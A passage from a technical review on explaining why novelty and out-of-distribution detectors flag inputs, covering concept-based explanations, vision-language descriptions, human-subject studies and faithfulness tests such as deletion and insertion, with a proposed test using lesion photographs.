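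| Detector | Places365: classifier's concepts | Places365: detector's concepts | Textures: classifier's concepts | Textures: detector's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.557 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.591 | 0.949 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.593 | 0.937 |

For energy and softmax confidence, the classifier's concepts had a classification completeness of 0.977, so accuracy fell only from 92.1% to about 90%. A detection completeness of 0.671 is a much larger loss, because it would reduce a detector's AUROC from 90% to 77%. Two refinements of softmax confidence gave similar results. With the detector's own concepts, all five detectors scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on Places365.

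A concept explanation, like a heatmap, therefore has to describe the detector rather than the classifier. The detector also seems to need more concepts than the classifier. In one comparison, removing near-duplicates left all 100 of the detector's concepts but only 44 of the classifier's 100.

Some of the gap may come from the rebuilding network. The formula assumes the best possible g, but Choi and colleagues trained g together with the concepts. Training a network only to preserve the class does not reward it for restoring details that only the detector uses, even if the concept scores contain them. But a network trained to reproduce novelty scores might do fairly well even with 100 random directions. Testing such directions would show how much of the 0.94 to 0.97 is due to the concepts.

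High completeness also doesn't guarantee the right explanation for each image, because AUROC summarises a whole collection. AUROC would stay the same if two novel images swapped scores. The penalty on differences between novelty scores reduces this risk, and the rebuilt scores had nearly the same distribution as the originals. But the scores of individual images can still differ when the distributions match.

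### From a vocabulary to one image

Choi and colleagues measure how much each concept matters by computing its Shapley value, with detection completeness for one predicted class as the payoff. For images that the classifier labels "collie", the energy detector's two most important concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The method learns directions without labels, so a person names each concept by describing the image patches that best match its direction.

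These values describe how the detector treats the class and are the same for every image labelled "collie". To explain a single decision, the researchers compare the image's concept scores with the average scores of correctly accepted collies. The detector wrongly accepted one Places365 photograph that was labelled "collie". Its score for furry dog skin was as high as a typical collie's, and the photograph did contain such fur, so the researchers call the error understandable.

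In another case, the detector flagged a horse from the familiar collection that the classifier had labelled "collie". The horse's scores looked nothing like a collie's, which suggests that the mistake began with the classifier. They also didn't match the usual pattern for horses, in which the main concepts were a round brown body and a brown oval face. The researchers suggest adding horses of other colours to the training data. This advice is useful if the explanation is right, which one could check by recolouring the horse and computing the score again.

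Making explanations clearer can make them less accurate. For the energy detector, putting more weight on the difference between accepted and flagged images made the two groups' concept patterns easier to tell apart, but beyond a point it lowered detection completeness. It also left fewer image patches that clearly matched each concept, which would make the concepts harder for users to understand.

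### Detectors that supply their own concepts and examples

Some newer detectors compute the novelty score from concepts or examples, which can then serve as the explanation. The concepts or examples shown to a user may still leave out some that were important to the score.

SAID, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applies sparse autoencoders to several layers of a classifier. In each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average features of training images from the predicted class. It flags images with low similarity. With a vision transformer, its average AUROC on new classes was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors.

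GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, named each feature by describing what the 25 training images that activated it most had in common. The same model also judged whether concepts fit the images in the test where they matched familiar images better than novel ones. It was told to reject a concept only if it clearly did not fit. That test does not check whether the concepts determined the score.

A list of an image's strongest concepts can leave out the reason for its low similarity to a class. Suppose the average collie has the values (1, 1) for fur and an oval face, and a new image has (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.71 instead of 1 because the image lacks the oval face. The image's strongest concept is fur, which fits both the image and the class, and a list of the strongest concepts cannot include the missing face.

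*STOOD-X* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2026) uses examples as well as concepts. Its detector finds the training images whose features are closest to those of the new image. A statistical test then compares the new image's distances to these neighbours with the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. The detector uses the test's p-value as its score and flags the image if the p-value is low. This p-value is the probability of seeing distances at least this large if the image belongs to the training distribution. The preprint, *STOOD-X METHODOLOGY* (2025), wrongly describes it as the likelihood that the image belongs to that distribution.

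The explanation shows the two nearest neighbours, much like the images retrieved in counterfactual-distance detection, and heatmaps for three features. The preprint gives two examples. In a familiar photograph of a tench, the heatmaps highlight the fish, a man's head and the background. In a novel image that the classifier labelled as a fox, with a p-value of 2%, the heatmap for the fox-face feature highlights a stone.

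An engineer could learn from these pictures that the classifier relies on people and backgrounds. The neighbours are also a faithful part of the explanation because the detector uses them, though it uses 500 and the user sees only two. But the heatmaps do not show how much each feature added to the distances, and the preprint does not test this.

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) groups training predictions by the concepts they rely on, then labels a new prediction as ordinary or an outlier by comparing it with the nearest group. It evaluates its explanations of flood maps and car detections by deleting and inserting concepts. Recording the novelty score during these changes would directly test an explanation of why a prediction was labeled an outlier.

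*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) presents an autoencoder that is also a classifier. It compresses an image into a code and chooses the class whose prototype, a learned typical code, is nearest. The novelty score is the larger of two rescaled numbers, one based on the distances to the prototypes and the other on reconstruction error. A user can therefore tell which of the two led to a flag.

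The autoencoder can also turn prototypes and codes back into pictures. On images from a camera on a commuter train, where people and trains were the familiar classes, it detected other objects with an AUROC of up to 88.8%. The pictures show that it often rebuilt background scenes to look like people. Prototypes were recognisable for digits and railway images but less so for the varied photographs in CIFAR-10. The researchers present these pictures as explanations without testing them. Reconstruction error here depends on a separate network's measure of visual similarity, so the differences a person notices may not be the ones that raised the score. The design also reduces classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the model classified 48.8% of images correctly, while most of the methods it was compared with reached more than 70%.

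### When there is no concept for what is new

Concepts learned from familiar data may not cover what makes an input novel. If no training photograph contained ink, the learned concepts may not represent it, and a purple stroke would then have to be explained in terms of skin, hair and borders. Choi and colleagues partly avoid this by also learning concepts from 30,000 everyday photographs that contain none of the 50 animals. Using altered versions of the training photographs instead worked almost as well, with a detection completeness of 0.940 for energy on Places365. With either source, the learned concepts may still not cover what makes a future input novel.

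One reply is that the absence of a familiar concept can itself explain why an input was flagged. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, and *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports experiments that agree with it. Novel images were harder to detect when shrunk to size than when cropped, which the paper attributes to cropping destroying more of the familiar overall structure.

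In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a detector. For each class, they combine the 20 most typical learned features into one concept vector. They add a little of the predicted class's vector to a new image's activations and measure how much that class's score rises. They flag the image if the rise is large, because a large rise suggests that the concept was missing.

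This works because the network rescales its activations before computing class scores. In a simplified version, the rescaling gives every activation vector a length of 1, and the class score is the first coordinate. Adding 0.1 of the concept to (1, 0), where it is already present, changes nothing after rescaling. Adding it to (0, 1), where the concept is absent, raises the class score by about 0.1. But adding it to (0, 2) raises the score by only 0.05, although the concept is just as absent. The novelty score thus also depends on the size of the activations, so a larger rise does not always mean that more of the concept is missing.

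Among the 13 methods compared, this one had the highest AUROC on retinal scans (93.7%) and tissue slides (95.3%), but on endoscopy images it reached 79.6%, below Mahalanobis distance at 84.1%. The researchers also showed a clinical expert groups of images that strongly activated one concept, together with a novel image that the classifier had confidently placed in the same class. The expert, who did not know which image was novel, picked it out and noted that it lacked features the others shared, including anatomical landmarks such as the opening at the lower end of the stomach.

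This is good evidence that the concepts have clinical meaning, but weaker evidence about flagged images in general, because the researchers chose novel images in which the concept was barely active. A random sample of flagged images would show how often a missing concept accounts for the decision.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a classifier may identify an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. A heatmap of an Irish setter cannot show this, so the researchers compute attributions for the "Irish setter" score on photographs of other dogs, where the snout is present and receives a negative value.

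They studied classifiers, but the method should also work for novelty scores. Attributing the score on images of ordinary collies would show whether fur lowers it. If it does, the absence of fur could help explain why an image was flagged. Hesse and colleagues are more sceptical of counterfactuals that swap content between images. Swapping in a snout also deletes whatever was there before, so the result does not show whether the added or the deleted part mattered.

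Naming a missing concept still gives only a vague account of what is new, because a horse, a car and a house number all lack a collie's face. This kind of explanation also fails when an image contains everything familiar plus something new, such as purple ink beside a fully visible lesion. If the detector flags such an image at all, the explanation "no typical border" would be false, and the concept vocabulary may not include "ink".

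The rebuilding step in detection completeness can help recognise this case. If a flagged photograph's novelty score drops sharply after the program rebuilds its activations from the concepts, the program probably flagged it for something the concepts do not cover. This happened at (2, 0), where the score fell to 1.05. In such cases, the program could report that it has no concept for the cause, instead of giving the doctor the nearest familiar one.

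### Explanations in words

Vision-language models have a much larger vocabulary, which includes ink. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses such models to describe unfamiliar classes that might appear, so that a detector can recognise them. When the novelty score depends on how well an image matches these descriptions, the best match is part of the calculation and can explain the flag faithfully. However, this explanation is limited to the kinds of object that the model described.

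In other systems, a model judges an image and explains its judgement in a sentence or two. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,586 such explanations from 11 models, mostly of photographs of manufactured products. A small language model extracts the verdict, the type of defect and its location from each explanation, and a fixed rule compares them with the annotations. The resulting correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those of human experts.

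An explanation with the right verdict and no false details scores 1. One false detail lowers the score to 0.5, and a wrong verdict lowers it to 0. The five models specialised in anomalies averaged 0.50 and the six general models averaged 0.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations were less complete for logical anomalies, such as a missing part, than for ordinary defects.

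Wang and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures whether the text is true of the image. A model that reached its verdict from the lighting could still get full marks by correctly describing a scratch. So could a model that gave the right verdict and no reason, which is why the researchers score completeness separately. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) uses "faithfulness" similarly for anomalies in time series. Its annotators rated 50 explanations of 25 plots, without knowing which of two models had written each one, on questions such as whether the claims were visible in the plot.

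Testing whether a model used the reason it gives requires changing the image. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this for models that answer questions about pictures:

1. Ask the model for an answer and an explanation.
2. Extract the visual concepts that the explanation cites.
3. Use an image generator to edit one of those concepts.
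4. Ask again, and check whether the answer and explanation change consistently.

An earlier study of 120 examples found substantial gaps between the reasons models gave and the changes that affected their answers. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) found such gaps again with verified edits and a wider range of questions, including some about driving scenes and spatial reasoning.

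Neither study asked models why an input was unusual, but the procedure would suit that question. If a model calls the lesion photograph unusual because of purple ink, the tester can remove the ink and ask again. As with other edits, the filled-in patch must not look unusual. If a separate detector flagged the photograph, the edited version must be run through that detector again, because a language model can describe the ink correctly even if the detector was responding to something else.

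## Studies with people and in working systems

An explanation of a flag may convince the doctor, help them predict which photographs the detector will flag, or help them decide which pictures to retake and which diagnoses to trust. Evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does the others. A heatmap highlighting the purple ink would probably convince most doctors, but it would mislead them about future flags if the detector was responding to something else.

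Flagging a case as out of distribution may improve a doctor's decision without any explanation, simply by making the doctor look again. The value of an explanation is what it adds to the flag, and few experiments have measured this.

### Rejecting a model for its labels

After comparing heatmaps from mismatched networks, Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heatmap: gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

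The classifier had learned ten dog breeds. In one condition, the dogs belonged to other breeds, so every label was wrong, and anyone who knew the breed could see this without a heatmap. Participants did not recommend the model, and they cited the wrong labels rather than the heatmaps as their reason. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap (p = 0.109).

Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be because the subject was familiar, and that people who know nothing about a task might not rely on the labels. Novelty detectors matter most in those unfamiliar tasks, because a label such as "benign" is much harder to check by eye than a dog's breed. The result also does not apply directly to explanations of a novelty score, because the maps explained the predicted breed.

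The maps made more difference when the labels revealed less about whether a model was faulty. Another model had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as snow or a canyon, and the test photographs had the same backgrounds. The table compares its mean ratings with those of a sound model.

| Heatmap | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
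| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one with the first two kinds of map, but slightly higher with integrated gradients. For every kind of map, most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some of these participants still recommended selling the model.

### Decisions about unfamiliar cases

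A much larger experiment used tasks in which people could not easily tell when a prediction was wrong. For *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described.

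The researchers created novel cases by leaving part of the data out of training. The pretrial model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, and the profession model from biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten novel cases. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of people without help and of the models alone. Guessing would score 50% in the first two tasks.

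| Task | Familiar cases: people, model | Novel cases: people, model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9, 68.4 | 55.9, 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0, 65.5 | 54.5, 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5, 84.1 | 68.4, 76.6 |

Other participants received explanations during training, and some also had them while making decisions. Static explanations coloured the features that counted for or against the prediction. Interactive ones also let people create their own counterfactuals by editing a defendant's details, or deleting words from a biography, and watching the prediction change. Neither interface flagged cases that were unlike the training data.

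On familiar cases, people did worse than the model alone in every condition. On novel cases the gap was generally smaller, but people never beat the model by a statistically significant margin. The gap narrowed in large part because the model became less accurate. In the pretrial task, its accuracy fell by 13 points, while unaided people's accuracy fell by 5.

In both tasks about defendants, people given interactive explanations were more likely than people given static ones to call the model's assistance useful, but they were no more accurate and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, they named age and type of offence more often as influences on their decisions, and prior convictions, one of the best predictors, less often. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often.

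The extra attention to age did not necessarily help, even though the novel defendants differed from the training data in age. An age slider shows only how the prediction changes between, say, 30 and 22, and does not reveal that the training data included nobody under 25.

In the pretrial task, participants who saw the model's predictions agreed with the wrong ones less often on novel cases than on familiar ones. The same difference appeared among participants who never saw the predictions, and who could therefore match the model's answers only by chance or for similar reasons. At least part of the difference must therefore come from people and the model making different mistakes about young defendants, rather than from justified distrust of the model.

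In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more on novel cases, by less than four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short biographies gave people too little information, so they relied on the model. Chiang and Yin studied this kind of reliance directly in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). They found, according to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), that people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution inputs, where it performed worse. Inputs that are difficult for the model can also be difficult for its users, who may then defer to it when they should be most careful.

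### Adding a warning

Warnings about unusual inputs can improve decisions. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people online to adjust an algorithm's numerical predictions. The best adjustments were larger for inputs unlike the training data, but people who saw both familiar and unusual inputs made adjustments that were too similar for the two kinds. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

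In a second experiment, a warning that an input's values were outliers reduced this distance by an average of 35%. A message confirming that the values were typical reduced it by 28%, and both messages together reduced it by 49%. If the first experiment's figures also hold for the second, people who saw both messages would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of input (2.43 × 0.51 = 1.24, and 2.76 × 0.51 = 1.41).

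The messages in *Warnings and Endorsements* gave people true information about the input but did not describe how the algorithm had used it. The study compared them with no message, so the gain supports flagging unusual inputs, not adding a heatmap to the flag. *DeepLens* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. Its 24 participants, all programmers and most of them aware of distribution shift, each used two versions of a tool for finding out-of-distribution texts. One version grouped the texts into clusters and highlighted words, and the other did neither. A difference between the versions would show the combined value of clustering and highlighting, but not the value of highlighting alone.

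### Predicting the detector

Few studies test whether people can anticipate a detector's decisions. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports one. Participants used health models for images, sound and motion data, and saw a score for how familiar each input was to the model. The score helped them decide when to trust the model, most for images and least for motion data. It also helped more when it was high than when it was low, so it seems to have reassured people more than it alerted them.

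Participants also tried to pick the inputs that would get high scores. The researchers compared their choices with the detector's using the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs chosen by both divided by the number chosen by at least one. If the detector and a participant each choose seven inputs and six are the same, the index is 6/8, or 0.75. The average index was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound and 0.64 for motion data.

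The researchers conclude that people had learned from the scores. The overlap alone does not prove this, because people can recognise some strange images without help, and the overlap was highest for images. If they did learn, it was from seeing scores rather than reasons. Heatmaps may add little to this ability. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

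People can also feel that they understand a system better while performing worse with it. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), 130 online workers checked the output of a model that classified cats and dogs. Each screen showed 15 images for 18 seconds. Five had wrong labels, and a yellow border marked these as low-confidence decisions. Half the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, while the other half saw errors on animals that the model had not learned, such as squirrels.

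The borders gave both groups the same information about confidence. But participants who saw errors on unfamiliar animals agreed more strongly that it was clear how the model worked (t = 2.09, p = 0.039), a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. They also made corrections faster but corrected fewer errors.

The difference in perceived clarity is weak evidence by itself. It was the only significant result among four comparisons of attitudes, and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The two groups also had slightly different tasks, since correcting the label on a squirrel meant choosing "other" instead of switching between "cat" and "dog". Still, the study shows why a questionnaire about clarity cannot replace a measurement of performance. An earlier experiment that Harris and colleagues describe gives better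 support for the flags themselves. People performed better and decided faster with a model that reported low confidence on errors and unfamiliar images than with one that reported high confidence on everything.

### Technicians and a building's energy use

In a working system, someone has to turn the explanation into a repair. Sipple and Youssef separate attribution, which the algorithm produces, from diagnosis, which a technician makes using the attribution and knowledge of the equipment. They call two attributions equivalent if both lead to the same diagnosis, even if the numbers differ.

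By this standard, how accurate an explanation must be depends on what its user does with it, and some disagreements between methods do not matter. In the example of the two thermometers that read 2 and 0, a technician who inspects both whenever their readings differ will do the same thing whether the attributions are (21.05, 0) or (12.5, 8.5). A technician who replaces whichever thermometer has the larger attribution will replace the first in both cases, but would replace the second if the attributions were (0, 17.05).

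Sipple and Youssef hypothesize that attributions reduce the work of technicians who must sort real faults from false alarms. Their tests of faulty equipment compared attributions with experts' labels and did not measure whether technicians found faults sooner.

Idé and Abe applied their method, likelihood compensation, to a real building. A commercial model predicted the building's energy use from 12 variables, and the researchers had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Likelihood compensation looks for corrections to the inputs that would make the observed energy use more likely. The researchers combined 24 hourly measurements into one set of attributions for the day. They asked domain experts for their opinion instead of online workers, because laypeople would find it hard to understand the system or what its operators need. The experts' feedback confirmed that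 the method was useful in practice.

This is valuable evidence that the method can run on a commercial system and produce output its intended users can interpret. Many methods could not run at all without training data. But an expert's approval mainly shows that an explanation is convincing. Experts who already suspect a cause will tend to approve of an attribution that agrees with them, just as clinicians may approve of a plausible list of features beside a flagged intensive-care record. Results from one site also cannot show how well the method would work in buildings with different sensors and faults. The anomaly was a gap between predicted and observed energy use, not an unfamiliar input.

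A single site could still provide evidence about how attributions affect decisions. Its operators could receive attributions with a random half of the alarms and only the alarm with the rest. Repair records would then show whether the attributions helped them find faults faster or more often. With enough alarms, the result would be reliable for that building.

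## What evaluation would show that an explanation is right

An explanation of why a detector flagged an input implies a testable prediction. If the detector flagged a photograph because of its purple ink, it should no longer flag the photograph once the ink is removed. If the claim is that the ink sets the photograph apart from the training data, the training photographs should contain no such ink, whether or not the detector responded to it. Removing the ink tests only the first claim, so the second requires a separate check of the training data.

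Even tests that are all meant to measure faithfulness can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively keep and remove the highlighted features. The third, infidelity, perturbs the input in many ways and measures how badly the attributions predict the changes in output.

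Suppose a photograph contains ink and a ruler, and either alone would trigger the flag. An explanation that names only the ink does well on sufficiency, because the flag stays when the ruler is removed, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the flag also stays when the ink is removed. The explanation is right if it means that the ink was enough to trigger the flag, but wrong if it means that the flag depended on the ink, so the evaluator has to decide which meaning is intended. Detection completeness, for example, tests sufficiency, because it measures how much of the detection remains when only the concepts are kept.

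### Deletion and insertion scores

The two best-known tests of heatmaps, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (2018). Deletion covers the highest-ranked pixels first. A heatmap scores well if the classifier's confidence falls quickly, which makes the area under the confidence curve small. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a quick rise in confidence is good. Neither test needs human annotations, which is an advantage because people don't know what the model used. Qiu and colleagues used deletion to test their corrected heatmaps.

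Deletion can penalise a correct heatmap when it is applied to a novelty score. Suppose a photograph scores 30 against a threshold of 20, the ink contributes 15 points, and a grey patch of the same size adds 18. Greying out the ink raises the score to 33, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted the ink appears wrong. Greying out ordinary skin would raise the score to 48, so comparing regions would still favour the ink. But this comparison relies on grey adding the same amount everywhere, and a patch that hides part of the lesion also removes familiar features. Insertion is even less suitable, because the empty image it starts from may be more novel than the photograph.

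*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how novel images become when some of their pixels are replaced. It tested 11 fills, meaning the replacement content, and computed the distance from each altered image to its nearest training image in the classifier's feature space, which is a common novelty score. Among the standard fills, those that removed more information about the class also made the images more novel. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

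The ranking of heatmaps under deletion also changed with how the covered pixels were filled. To see why, suppose a linear model gives a large weight to a black pixel, which has value 0. Setting covered pixels to 0 doesn't change this pixel, so it scores as irrelevant. Adding random brightness to it changes the output a lot, so it scores as important. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models, filling with 0 favours integrated gradients and occlusion, while adding random brightness favours plain gradients.

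One proposed solution is a fill optimised to produce no activation in the classifier's last hidden layer. It removed information while introducing less novelty than the other fills. But it is a risky choice for testing a novelty detector because, under the familiarity hypothesis, unfamiliar objects also produce weak activation.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that a model's response to an input with parts deleted depends on its random starting weights and its designers' choices, because it was not trained to handle such inputs. The paper accepts that when a given trained model's confidence falls after a deletion, the deletion caused the fall. This makes its objection more precise than the common one that nobody can tell whether the lost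 information or the strangeness of the altered input is responsible.

One example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the test replaces it with a mask symbol. The altered input is the same for every word and was not in the training data. Each importance score therefore depends partly on the model's arbitrary output for that input.

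Hase and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every training text with most of its words masked at random and the label unchanged. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked texts and lowered their accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the best sufficiency score found by random search was −1.5 for ordinary models and 15.4 for the retrained ones, where lower is better. Ordinary models had seemed easier to explain because unfamiliar inputs readily push their confidence to an extreme.

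Random search tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Only one of the methods tested, a more efficient search, consistently beat random search. A good score on such a test can therefore come from trial and error.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) use a related remedy in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then delete a random part of the highlighted region, never removing more than they masked during fine-tuning. To check this test, they replaced growing shares of a heatmap from an established method with noise. A working test should rank the least noisy version first.

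The table shows the rank correlation between the known order and the order each test produced. A value of −1 is perfect, and a positive value means noisier heatmaps tended to do better. "Retraining" is ROAR, which trains a new model on images without the highlighted pixels. "Partial deletion" removes a random part of the region without fine-tuning the model.

| Images and heatmap | Full deletion | Retraining | Partial deletion | F-Fidelity |
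|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Full deletion and retraining sometimes ranked the heatmaps in almost the reverse of their known order. Retraining can fail because the shape of the deleted region may reveal the class. F-Fidelity did best, but partial deletion did equally well in three of the four cases, which means that much of the gain came from deleting less. The known order is also correct only if the original heatmap was good, because adding noise to a bad one may not make it worse.

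These remedies are harder to apply to a novelty detector, because training it on masked images makes it treat masks as normal. An explanation that passes the test then describes the retrained detector, which may use a different rule from the original. Deploying the retrained detector would solve that problem, but it might no longer flag a photograph partly covered by tape.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: it must predict the effects of interventions, and the model must have trained on inputs altered in the same way. The second condition cannot fully hold for novelty scores, because a photograph correctly flagged as out-of-distribution is unfamiliar to the model even before it is altered. A more realistic requirement is that the alteration itself adds no novelty.

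### When every heatmap looks random

A poor fill can also hide real differences between explanations. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps for a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random map and three of the methods they tested, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout traces attention through the layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

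| Heatmap | Black patches | Darkest value in the scan | Patches left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

When deleted patches were filled with black, the methods barely differed from a random map. This black was darker than anything in the test scans, and it seems to have disrupted the prediction wherever it was placed, so the order of deletion hardly mattered. With attention masking (last column), which makes the transformer ignore the deleted patches, Grad-CAM did far better than random. Filling patches with the scan's own darkest value separated the methods almost as well, so much of the benefit may come from staying within the normal range of brightness.

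The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the results come from one task. Attention masking could also work for a detector that uses a transformer's features. The evaluator would first have to mask patches of familiar scans and confirm that their novelty scores stay low.

### Comparison with maps that ignore the detector

Poolpol and colleagues' random map is a control that shows whether a test can distinguish between explanations at all. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) centres on such controls. Its detector classifies photographs in online marketplace reviews as real or AI-generated. It does not score novelty, but the evidence can likewise be spread over the whole image.

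The study tested 15 attribution methods and three control maps that never use the detector: a random map, a blob in the centre and a map of the image's edges. For each map, it measured how far the detector's score fell when the highlighted regions were blurred, and how well the map matched the part of the photograph that an AI tool had been asked to edit. The table shows some results for 200 edited photographs.

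| Map | Extra fall in score compared with random | Match with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | 0.183 |
| Centre of the image | 0.037 | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 |

The centre blob matched the edited regions much better than occlusion did, because people tend to edit objects near the middle of a photograph. However, its effect on the score was not reliably different from that of a random map. A test against annotations alone would therefore have ranked the centre blob above occlusion, even though the blob contains no information about the detector.

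Of the 15 methods, 12 beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 beat it on fully generated ones. With an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, none beat the random map. A score that hardly changes with the image gives every map the same result. With that earlier detector, filling the regions with an average colour instead of a blur also reversed the apparent advantage of one family of methods. Kuturin and colleagues therefore require an explanation to beat the best control under more than one fill, but they don't regard even that as proof of faithfulness.

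### Replacing the region with normal content

To test an explanation of a novelty score, it is natural to replace the features it names with values the detector would accept. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) describes an early version of this test for tabular data. It replaced those features with their averages, or with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and measured the change in the anomaly score.

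Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, did the same with recordings of a machine that planes wood. They replaced the highlighted moments with the autoencoder's reconstruction and computed

faithfulness = max(1 − E₂/E₁, 0)

where E₁ and E₂ are the reconstruction errors before and after. If the error falls from 10 to 6, the score is 0.4. The maximum hides an important case, because a replacement that makes the recording more anomalous gets the same score of 0 as one that changes nothing.

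The best explanation by this measure was the map of reconstruction errors. But the test favours that map, because replacing the moments that have the largest errors with their reconstructions will almost inevitably reduce the total error. A gradient map agreed best with the moments that experts had marked, which confirms that agreement with experts and effect on the score measure different things.

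In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) added the missing control by comparing targeted removals with random ones. Their system describes a video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, then regenerates the video's features with part of the graph removed. Removing the chains of events that lead to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points. Removing the same number of random elements changed AUROC by between −1.1 and +1.5 points, although the features changed about as much.

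The results depended heavily on how the generator was trained. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained it to make the removal of relevant events produce distinctive features, random removals often lowered performance just as much. For one detector, random removals lowered it by 42 points, while removing the relevant events didn't lower it at all. A generator that has learned to produce the expected contrast can't provide fair evidence of that contrast. There is some doubt about the main result too, because the component that encodes the graph had also learned to separate relevant removals from the full graph. Without that training, both kinds of removal had the same small effect. The results also describe a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, so they can't confirm the explanation of a single video.

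A test for the lesion photographs could combine the best parts of these studies:

1. Take photographs that the detector flagged, and mark the same share of each one, such as the top 5% of pixels in its heatmap.
2. Fill the marked region with ordinary skin, using a program that did not train with this detector.
3. Compute the novelty score again, and record how far it fell and whether the flag cleared.
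4. Repeat this for random regions of the same size and similar shape in the same photograph.
5. Repeat it for the region that a person finds strangest.

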